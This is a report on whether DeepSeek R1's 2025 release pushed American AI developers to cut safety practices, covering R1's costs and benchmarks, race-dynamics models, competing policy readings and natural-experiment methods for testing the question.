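# Did DeepSeek R1 Make US AI Developers Less Careful? Company and Political Responses, 2025–2026

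## What DeepSeek released and why it became a test of AI safety

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek, owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a large language model called DeepSeek-R1. It performed nearly as well as o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI, on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Its price was a small fraction of o1's, and anyone could download it. Within a week it had alarmed investors and drawn a comment from the US president. Some observers expected it to make American frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time) less careful about safety. Those companies' actions in 2025 and 2026 provide a way to test that expectation.

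### The model, its price and its licence

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, a model it had released a month earlier. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word). *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains how this works. The network contains many specialised blocks called experts, and it processes each token with one shared expert and 8 of 256 others. Such a model needs a lot of memory but only modest computation per token.

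DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to turn V3 into a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes the procedure. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, software checked them, and training made the answers that beat the group's average more likely. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first version, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and trained it again with curated examples and with extra rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

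| | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.55 | $15 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $60 |

DeepSeek took its o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Epoch AI found eleven benchmarks with scores for both models, and o1 was ahead on six. Two of the eleven are different measures of the same Codeforces contests, so the count is about even. Epoch AI still suspected that o1 was somewhat better, because developers tend to publish results that make their own models look good.

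OpenAI's o1 cost about 27 times as much as R1. The R1 prices in the table come from DeepSeek's launch notice (2025), and VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* compared them with OpenAI's. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to profit margins, with DeepSeek selling at close to cost and OpenAI charging a large markup. On that view, OpenAI had room to lower its prices without first cutting its costs.

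DeepSeek also released R1 with open weights, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify the model. It chose the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and explicitly allowed distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The economist Taboga (2026) argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that once the weights are public, any company with rented chips can serve the model, so the cost of renting chips limits the price and no single seller controls it.

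### What the training cost figures leave out

The training cost that caused the stir, about $5.6 million, was for the base model V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this total excludes earlier research and the trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data.

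DeepSeek later disclosed that the reinforcement learning stage cost $294,000 at the same assumed rental price: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training examples and $82,000 for R1. Before that disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated the stage's cost at around $1 million.

Neither figure includes salaries, overheads or experiments. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #47* that the figures may also omit work OpenAI had already paid for, since DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but denies deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pretraining.

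Some people suspected that the $5.6 million figure was false. Epoch AI checked it using a standard rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do that in 55 days at roughly 23% of their theoretical speed, which is a modest and believable rate. Taboga notes that later analyses raised doubts about DeepSeek's mostly self-reported efficiency. The figure is still plausible as the cost of one successful training run, but it is a poor guide to the cost of building a company that can carry one out.

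Even so, the training run was cheap compared with those for American models. Taboga cites estimates from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that training compute cost $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If a near-frontier model could cost so much less to train, American developers had to expect more rivals than they had planned for.

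### The week to 27 January 2025

R1 came out on Monday, 20 January, but according to Taboga, share prices moved mainly between the close of trading on Friday, 24 January, and the close on the following Monday, after data on the popularity of DeepSeek's app and outside analyses of the model had spread. The app climbed to the top of Apple's US App Store over the weekend and was still there late on Monday, Axios reported in *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*.

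On Monday 27 January Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, closed 17.0% below its Friday price. The Nasdaq 100 index fell 3.0%, and the main index of semiconductor shares fell 9.1%. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "positive development" and "a wakeup call for our industries". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called R1 "impressive", promised that OpenAI would "deliver much better models", and argued that computing power mattered more than ever.

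Share prices are a poor measure of how much pressure DeepSeek's release put on the companies that build models. Investors were mostly revising their estimates of how many chips the industry would buy, and chipmakers suffered the heaviest losses. Meta, which develops its own models, gained 1.9% over the same two trading days. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers that matter most here, had no listed shares. The fall also coincided with earnings season, which may have contributed to it, and Taboga does not try to separate the two effects.

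### Why a close rival might make developers less careful

The worry people had about R1, that competition would make AI developers less careful, is older than R1. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set it out carefully in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. In their account, responsible development includes testing a system's safety and security, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. This takes time and money, and delay is especially damaging to a company if the first to market wins the most customers.

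If two companies are close to finishing similar models and one skips a month of testing, it becomes more likely to finish first, which gives the other a reason to skip a month too. If both do, their chances of finishing first are roughly what they were before, but both models are riskier. Each company might have preferred that both keep testing, but neither can ensure that alone, which economists call a collective action problem.

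Askell and colleagues note that the further a company is ahead of its nearest competitor, the less incentive it has to trade safety for speed. R1 made the American lead look small. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American developers in software efficiency, and the gap looked even smaller on benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a general pattern in which companies respond to a competitor's announced breakthrough by rushing out their own releases, often cutting planned safety evaluations short.

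Predictions about DeepSeek in particular came quickly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, warned in an interview that DeepSeek's rise could intensify competition between the AI superpowers, and that they might overlook safety as they tried to outpace each other (VinFuture Prize, *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*). In *DeepSeek, ChatGPT and the race towards artificial general intelligence*, Ledeatte (2025) expected the increased competition to speed up progress at the expense of safety.

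The argument has weaknesses, though, some of which its proponents point out. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, but they grant that this may not hold, because a company that arrives second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Unsafe products can also damage a company's reputation, bring lawsuits and invite regulation. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often once they had fallen behind. American developers in January 2025 had lost some of their lead but had not fallen behind, so the result applies to them only loosely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly concludes that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who thinks it did in a given setting has to show it there.

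R1 looked like an opportunity to do that. Its release had a precise date, no American developer had chosen it, and the shock was large enough that a reaction should be visible. It therefore resembled a natural experiment, an event outside the control of the people under study that lets an observer compare their behaviour with and without it. (Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, later supplied a second such shock.) But nobody observed what the same companies would have done without R1. If a developer tested less in April 2025 than in April 2024, R1 may not be the reason. Even a change that R1 did cause may not have made anything less safe.

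### What would count as erosion

In this report, a safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as tests before release, the model's refusal of dangerous requests, filters, security against theft, and published safety reports. Safety erosion means that a developer's safeguards have become weaker, in practice or in written policy, compared with what the developer did or promised before.

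The last part of that definition sets the baseline. A developer whose safeguards were always poor has not eroded them, and DeepSeek's own safety record is not evidence about American companies. Erosion can also be slow. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how organisations under production pressure gradually come to accept one warning sign after another. If a developer takes only slightly less care with each release, comparing consecutive releases will miss the change, and the observer has to look back a year or more.

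Six outcomes can be checked: launch dates, prices, open weights, safety testing and the reports on it, written safety policies, and law. The first three are ordinary business decisions that become a safety matter only if something else happens.

An earlier launch is harmless if the developer had already finished its tests and was only waiting to release the model. It erodes safety practices if the developer shortens testing to launch sooner, so that testers miss a dangerous ability or publish their findings after the public already has access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an incentive to shorten testing, because a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

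A price cut affects safety less directly. Askell and colleagues use price wars as their example of competition that hurts companies and mostly benefits consumers. A price cut would weaken safeguards only if it reduced the developer's income and the developer then spent less on safety staff or on computing power for tests. A company that lowers prices because its models have become cheaper to run need not make those cuts.

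Open weights come closest to being a safety problem in themselves. DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that users can undo a public model's protections by training it further. The developer also can't monitor how people use the model. The Center for AI Safety contrasted this with Google, which had closed accounts that hackers used to misuse its Gemini models. Nobody can cut off hackers that way when they run a model on their own machines. Whether such a release makes the world more dangerous depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. A weak open model adds very little risk when a stronger one is already free to download.

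Testing, reports and written policies are themselves safeguards, so weakening them is erosion by definition. The two most important kinds of document are system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a developer's published report on the safety tests of a particular model. A safety framework is its standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they require. Erosion includes running fewer tests than before, or publishing a system card late after promising it at launch. Some frameworks also contain a rival clause, which lets the developer change its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. Such a clause makes one company's precautions depend on another's conduct, as people worried about competition would expect.

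AI developers influence the law but do not decide it. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't keep cutting safety to beat each other to market, since they also profit from being first. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make safety failures expensive. AI companies faced few such rules at the time of that paper. That can remain true if politicians accept competition from a foreign rival as a reason to drop or postpone regulation, and companies have a motive to offer them that reason. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, saw race dynamics as contributing directly to lobbying for deregulation.

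## Three readings of what R1 did to AI safety

People who wrote about R1 in early 2025 mostly agreed that it was good and cheap, but they disagreed about how it would affect safeguards at American companies. Some expected it to weaken those safeguards (the erosion reading). Others thought it changed little, because American companies were already racing one another and R1 followed a cost trend they knew about (the continuity reading). Still others wanted lighter rules because they thought an American lead was itself a protection (the race-ahead reading). The first two readings are rival accounts of what happened, but the third is mostly a view about what should happen, so it is compatible with either, and some people combined it with one of them.

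### The erosion reading and the race model behind it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the idea that a close race makes developers careless. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

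A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With *n* teams in the same position, each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But its AI is also riskier by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops lowering safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger *μ* raises it, because cutting precautions helps a team less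 when capability matters more to who wins.

Now suppose every team knows every team's capability. Only the gap between the best team and the runner-up, *Δ*, then matters. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety more than *Δ* below the leader's level, *s*. Its AI would then be safe with probability *s* − *Δ* at best, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level and is therefore more careful when its lead is larger.

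In a middle case, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, and the weaker teams take the risks. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 1. The inputs are arbitrary, so only the comparisons between cells are meaningful.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
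| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader has more reason to cut precautions when it knows that the runner-up is close than when it knows nothing. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. The winner of a large field is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

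A hypothetical example shows how a shrinking lead can reduce the time available for testing. A company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to test its model for four months before release. If the rival launches as soon as its own model is ready, the company still launches two months earlier. With a three-month lead, the same testing would make the company launch one month after its rival. To launch first, it would have to finish testing in less than three months.

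R1 plausibly moved several of the model's variables in the dangerous direction at once. It added a team to the race. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed paper, so everyone could see how capable that team was. Since the team was Chinese, American companies and officials may have minded losing to it more than losing to each other.

The model leaves out a lot, though. It has one race and one winner, whereas AI companies launch new models every few months and the runner-up still finds customers. In the model, no customer, court or regulator punishes a careless team. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's choice depends only on the team directly behind it. If that team was Google or Anthropic in January 2025, DeepSeek's arrival in third or fourth place gave OpenAI no new reason to be less careful.

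Writers who feared erosion at the time argued less from theory than from what they expected people to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long and widely read surveys of AI news, took Altman's promise of earlier releases to mean that OpenAI would go faster and take fewer precautions. He feared even more that R1 could set off a political panic like the one around 1960, when American politicians worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. In such a panic, the United States would rush to build superhuman AI before China did, and officials would pressure companies to drop safety work they might otherwise have done. He thought this would be self-defeating even as a way to win, because nobody can sensibly hand the most valuable tasks to an AI they can't trust.

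Mowshowitz did not think R1 was a technical shock. In a later post, *DeepSeek: Don't Panic*, he praised Anthropic head Dario Amodei's explanation of why the model fitted existing trends, but objected to Amodei's call for America to race. In his view, the damage comes from how people react, and an exaggerated belief about R1 can do as much damage as a true one, so showing that R1 was unremarkable would not refute him.

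Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, also worried about the reaction. His article *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek* argued that the more people believe they are in an existential race with China, the less safely companies will build AI. He thought some venture capitalists like that belief partly because it gives them an argument against regulation. He wrote that American companies had at least tried to outline ways of building powerful AI safely, while DeepSeek had "not said one word about AI safety". People who want faster progress could use that contrast to argue that American companies should abandon their safety work or invest less in it. Newton discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

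Newton's remark about DeepSeek's silence almost immediately looked too strong. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, published on 28 January, Singer (2025) counted DeepSeek among the Chinese firms whose safety promises were coming to resemble Western ones. Promises are easy to make, but an American company that wanted to point to a rival with no interest in safety had a slightly weaker case than Newton supposed.

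Steven Adler had led research on dangerous capabilities at OpenAI. On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, he announced that he had left the company. In posts quoted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that the industry was "stuck in a really bad equilibrium". Even if one company wants to develop AI responsibly, others can "cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", which pushes everyone to speed up. BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits* noted that Adler had resigned in mid-November, two months before R1, and that his posts did not name DeepSeek, so they are better evidence of a race that was already under way than of a reaction to R1.

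Adler did write about DeepSeek by name in May, in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (Adler, 2025). He says that R1 itself posed little specific risk, because it had copied general reasoning skill from o1 and nothing outright dangerous. He was concerned that anyone could download something similar to o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it in September 2024. If a future model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, an equivalent without safeguards might follow just as quickly.

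He added that because no American law required safety tests, a company that delayed a launch to do them carefully took a "competitive penalty". He proposed a legal minimum testing period for the leading models, which would make every company wait, so none would lose its place by doing so.

Competition can also make products safer, as Adler concedes in *Don't rely on a race to the top*. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, and once one company fixes the problem, its competitors have to fix it too. Anthropic calls the hoped-for result a "race to the top". Adler objects that this pressure doesn't reach every company, or doesn't reach them all soon. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Customers also notice that a model flatters them or breaks their code much sooner than they notice that nobody tested whether it can help with biological weapons, so the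 pressure is probably weakest on the most serious risks.

If the erosion reading is right, the decline should start or steepen soon after January 2025. It should also be sharpest at OpenAI, which had been the only company with a model like o1 on the market.

### The continuity reading

Amodei gave the most detailed argument that R1 was nothing out of the ordinary. His January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, begins by explaining that spending more on training gives steadily better results. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding ways to get the same result for less money. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and he guessed that all sources of efficiency together now cut it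 by a factor of about 4 a year.

He then applied this trend to DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, for what he called "a few $10M's". If costs fell fourfold per year, an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. Amodei judged V3 somewhat worse than Sonnet, by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year before. Eight times DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his description of Sonnet's cost. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

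R1 impressed him less than V3. Companies had only just begun using reinforcement learning to make models reason, and they were spending so little on it that an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a short while, any company with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model cheaply. He expected that to end as everyone spent more. He also doubted that DeepSeek was a tiny outsider. It reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, and he guessed this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American companies had.

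On this account, the news gave American developers little reason to change their plans. Amodei expected American companies to reach similar savings on their own and spend them on smarter models, as they had before. He estimated that DeepSeek was 7 to 10 months behind them. He saw only one thing as new, that a Chinese company had been first to show the expected fall in cost, and he called that geopolitically significant.

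Amodei had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor, and outsiders can't check much of his calculation. The factor of 4 is a guess, the factor of 2 is his own judgement, and he gives only a vague figure for what Sonnet cost. I would have little trust in the conclusion if it rested on him alone.

 Several people with different interests agreed with it, however.

The journalist Garrison Lovely asked researchers at leading American AI companies about R1. One said the results were within the range they would expect from ordinary algorithmic progress, and another said nothing about them was unexpected. Both spoke anonymously and had reason to defend their employers, though Lovely notes that none of the researchers worked with customers. A Chinese AI engineer reached the same view in a rebuttal of Amodei, Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, which called R1 the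 predictable next step for any team with enough capital and engineering skill.

Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, explained that a rival could catch up so fast because the methods that teach a model to reason are lines of code and needed little computing power at that stage. A good research team can rediscover them, and no export control prevents that. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* found the work impressive but denied that China had caught up. Yasir Atalan, in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, rejected the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. He argued that AI companies build on each other's published work in a continuous contest, so a single launch is much less decisive.

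The continuity reading rests on the cost trend and on the fact that American companies already had close rivals at home. Newton, despite his worries, wrote in Platformer that anyone who put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had known for over a year that the answers were about equally good. Google had released a very cheap reasoning model only days before the panic, and hardly anyone had noticed.

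Complaints about safety at OpenAI also began before R1, so DeepSeek can't have started them. Nolan recalls that Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's research on controlling superhuman AI, left in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left.

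In the race model's terms, the two leading teams were already nearly tied, so adding another team just behind them changes the leader's choice very little. This is hardly reassuring, because safeguards may have been weakening all along for reasons that would have continued without DeepSeek.

The continuity reading looks weaker in two places. First, Ball points out that R1 was the first model to match o1 publicly, ahead of anything from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. DeepSeek may therefore briefly have been OpenAI's nearest visible rival in reasoning models, although Newton's example of the Google model counts against this. Second, researchers inside the companies knew about the trend, but most investors, customers and members of Congress did not. R1's release could therefore change what a company's board wanted or what a politician would vote for, even if engineers learned nothing new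 from it. This makes the continuity reading more convincing about testing inside companies than about law.

If this reading is right, any decline in safeguards should be visible before January 2025 and continue afterwards at about the same pace. We should also see companies cite each other as their reason for hurrying at least as often as they cite DeepSeek.

### The race-ahead reading

Adam Thierer works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. In three essays and testimony to Congress, Thierer (2025) argued that the United States should respond to R1 by moving faster and regulating less.

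Thierer argues that AI matters to almost every industry and to the military, so the country that leads in it gains economic and military strength. It also gains cultural influence. R1 avoids subjects that the Chinese Communist Party forbids, and he expects this censorship to spread with cheap Chinese models. He compares this with twentieth-century entertainment, arguing that the world was better off because American films and broadcasts reached more people than Soviet propaganda did.

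He then doubts that agreements could stop China from taking the lead. Safety treaties, he writes, would "only tie the hands of Western nations". He cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then violated by secretly developing biological weapons on a massive scale. He also expects little from export controls, since Chinese developers had made impressive progress despite them. He sees outpacing China as the remaining option, so he wants to remove whatever slows American developers, above all the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

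The illustration with the six-month lead also supports this argument. Suppose a law requires four months of testing and the company is three months ahead of a Chinese rival that ignores the law. Because the company obeys, the rival launches first. Adler's minimum testing period works well between two American companies, because both must wait, but it doesn't delay a company in Hangzhou. Adler accepts this and wants international agreements as well as domestic law.

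Thierer argues against laws and treaties, but he does not ask companies to test less or to publish less about their tests. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, went further and told American companies to stop campaigning for regulation and to "cut out all of the cruft" that has nothing to do with winning. The two also differ on what keeps people safe. Thompson thinks nobody can stop the technology, and that many openly available AIs are safer than a few controlled by "an unaccountable board".

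Thompson's main evidence is GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI held back the full version in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. Six years later anyone could download a vastly better model, and Thompson concludes that the attempt at control had "utterly failed". The example is weaker than he makes it sound, because OpenAI meant the delay to be temporary. In the announcement he quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that others could reproduce its work and said that it wanted to give people more time to discuss the consequences.

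Ball combines two of the readings, agreeing with Amodei that R1 did not end America's lead and with Thierer that state laws might. He expected as many as a thousand AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, some of them onerous, and warned of a patchwork of vague and conflicting rules. He also thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, since neither o1 nor R1 could do anything truly dangerous, but he allowed that this might change as models improved. His case for light rules would therefore weaken if models became more capable, regardless of what China did.

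Amodei gives the most concrete account of why a lead would protect anyone, but he draws a different conclusion from it. In his essay, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. If China could get that many, both countries would have such systems, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies would lead alone for a while, and they might then keep the lead for a long time because AI systems can help build better ones. Amodei used this to argue for stricter controls on chip exports, which slow China down without requiring American companies to skip tests.

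His argument shows a gap in the case for lighter rules. In the race model, a lead makes the world safer because it gives the leader time to take precautions. A country that gives up precautions to get ahead has already given up the safety that the lead was supposed to provide. Thierer could answer that a lead also keeps powerful AI out of the hands of an authoritarian government, which is worth having even if nobody tests more carefully. But that benefit lasts only as long as the lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* observes that the top benchmark rankings change monthly and give no durable advantage.

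Adler also argues in *Contain and verify* that building powerful AI first would not stop China from building it later. If China's AI could disrupt American control of nuclear weapons even a small percentage of the time, it would hardly matter that the United States had built a better one earlier. To be safe, the United States would have to know that China had stopped trying, and methods for checking that are badly underdeveloped.

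### The argument that a close race calls for a truce

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, accept for the sake of argument that R1 brought China level with the United States, but reject the conclusion that the United States should therefore compete harder. They ask the reader to imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead should run, but one who starts level should want to call the race off if the opponent will agree.

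By this reasoning, a country that dislikes risk should find a truce more attractive as the gap closes. When one side is far ahead, it can expect to dominate the other with little danger of ruin. When the sides are level, each has a real chance of being permanently dominated, so the race is worth less on average and its possible outcomes vary more. A country that accepts a truce gives up the hope of dominating the world but keeps most of what AI promises in growth, science and medicine.

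Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI is unlike a footrace because the size of the lead matters. An AI that is 5% better might bring 5% more power, and one that is 10% better might bring 20% more. Economists would say that such a race has momentum, since each step ahead is worth more than the one before. Goldstein and Salib reply that this gives a country reason to race hard when it is already well ahead. Two countries that are nearly level gain least from the next step, and each can cancel the other's investment by matching it.

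This reply assumes that the other side can match the investment in time. If a small lead grows quickly, as Amodei thought it might once AI helps to build AI, an early lead could decide the outcome, and two evenly matched competitors would have strong reasons to race. A footrace is also easier to call off than the AI race because both runners can see whether the other has stopped.

For the real race, they propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two countries would share control and profits equally and receive the most powerful systems at the same moment, so neither would be tempted to strike before the other caught up. Each would still suspect the other of racing in secret. To address this, they point to New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, though they admit that its checks broke down after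 the invasion of Ukraine. They argue that building the best AI takes huge, conspicuous computing facilities, so the two governments would only need to watch those.

That is a partial answer to Thierer's example of Soviet cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections, and a weapons laboratory is much easier to hide than a million chips. R1 weakens this answer a little, because DeepSeek got close to the frontier with 2,048 chips for its main training run. Goldstein and Salib respond that the same methods on a massive cluster would produce something far better, so the largest clusters would still be the ones to watch. Their argument also concerns governments, so it gives OpenAI or Google no reason to slow down on their own. American companies would keep racing each other unless the truce covered them too.

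### Where the readings part

Few of these writers went through the outcomes one by one. The table sets out what their arguments imply.

| Outcome | Erosion | Continuity | Race-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch dates | Companies launch sooner by shortening tests | Launches keep their earlier pace | Faster launches help to preserve the lead |
| Prices | Price cuts squeeze spending on safety | Prices keep falling as before | Cheap American models win users from Chinese ones |
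| Open weights | Companies release models they would have held back | Companies follow their existing plans | More American open models, at little added risk |
| Testing and reports | A clear drop after January 2025 | Any drop began earlier | No drop needed |
| Written policies | New exceptions that refer to rivals | Changes follow from older pressures | Companies shed promises that slow them |
| Law | Politicians cite R1 to block rules, and risk rises | Opponents of regulation use R1 for what they already wanted | Lighter rules bring faster progress without more harm |

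The erosion and continuity readings differ mainly on timing and on which rival mattered. A company that shortened its tests in 2024 and did so again in 2025 fits the continuity reading better. A company that kept its tests steady until it cut them in the spring of 2025 fits the erosion reading, especially if its managers named DeepSeek as the reason. The two readings are hard to tell apart when a company speeds up in response to an American competitor that was responding to R1.

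R1's effect on law is a separate question from its effect on developers. Brookings (2025) included a prediction from 30 January that some people would use R1 as a reason to eliminate domestic oversight of AI. That could happen even if no developer changed its tests. It could also happen without R1 having much effect, if the same people would have opposed the same rules with a different argument.

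The race-ahead reading depends on three other conditions. Safety rules must slow American companies enough to matter against a lead of some months, Chinese developers must continue without comparable limits, and the lead must do some good while it lasts. If an American company gains two months on DeepSeek but launches two months earlier, it has no extra time to find out what its model can do.

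## Can a single release show what competition does?

Nobody observed what American developers would have done in 2025 without R1, so every claim about its effect on their safeguards depends on a guess about what they would have done. People who study new laws and health programmes face the same problem, and their methods show how good such a guess can be in this case.

Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) write in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* that the event in a natural experiment must divide a population into groups with different exposure to it. One of their examples is the minimum alcohol price that Scotland introduced in 2018. England had no such policy, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries before and after the change.

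R1's release would help show what competition does if it met three conditions. It should have been a surprise, because a company that expected it may have reacted early. Its date should be clear, so that observers can separate what companies did before the release from what they did after. There must also be some way to estimate what would have happened without it, and the best is usually to look at similar developers that R1 did not affect.

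### How a trend can pass for an effect

The simplest estimate subtracts the situation before an event from the situation after it. Let *A*₁ be the number of days a company spent testing a model before the event, and *A*₂ the number afterwards:

before-and-after estimate = *A*₂ − *A*₁

This is correct only if nothing would have changed without the event. In the following invented example, company A competes with DeepSeek, company B does not, and R1 comes out just after the end of 2024.

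| Days of testing per model | Mid-2024 | End of 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Company B | 70 | 50 | 30 |

For company A the estimate is 40 − 60 = −20 days. But company A had also cut 20 days in the previous half-year, and if it had continued at that rate, it would have reached 40 days anyway. The estimate could therefore look like a serious loss of care due to R1 even if R1 had no effect.

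One remedy is to extend the company's own earlier trend and look for a break in it. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* explains that this separates the effect of an event from "secular change", which would have happened regardless. The method needs a long series of measurements, but a frontier developer releases only a few major models a year. Another event on the same date could also have caused the break. According to *Are We in Control?*, researchers commonly consider designs with a comparison group more robust, because the counterfactual comes from real cases and not only from a projected trend.

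The usual method with a comparison group is difference-in-differences. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the figures for company B, then

difference-in-differences estimate = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

The estimate is the change at the exposed company minus the change at the unexposed one. Here it is (40 − 60) − (30 − 50) = 0, so R1 had no effect. If company B had cut its testing only from 50 days to 45, the estimate would be −20 − (−5) = −15 days, and R1 would account for 15 of the 20 days company A cut.

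*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions the formula needs. The main one is parallel trends, which means that without the event, both companies would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Company A's counterfactual is then *A*₁ + (*B*₂ − *B*₁), or 60 − 20 = 40 days, and subtracting that from *A*₂ gives the formula. The event must also have had no effect before it happened and no effect on the comparison group.

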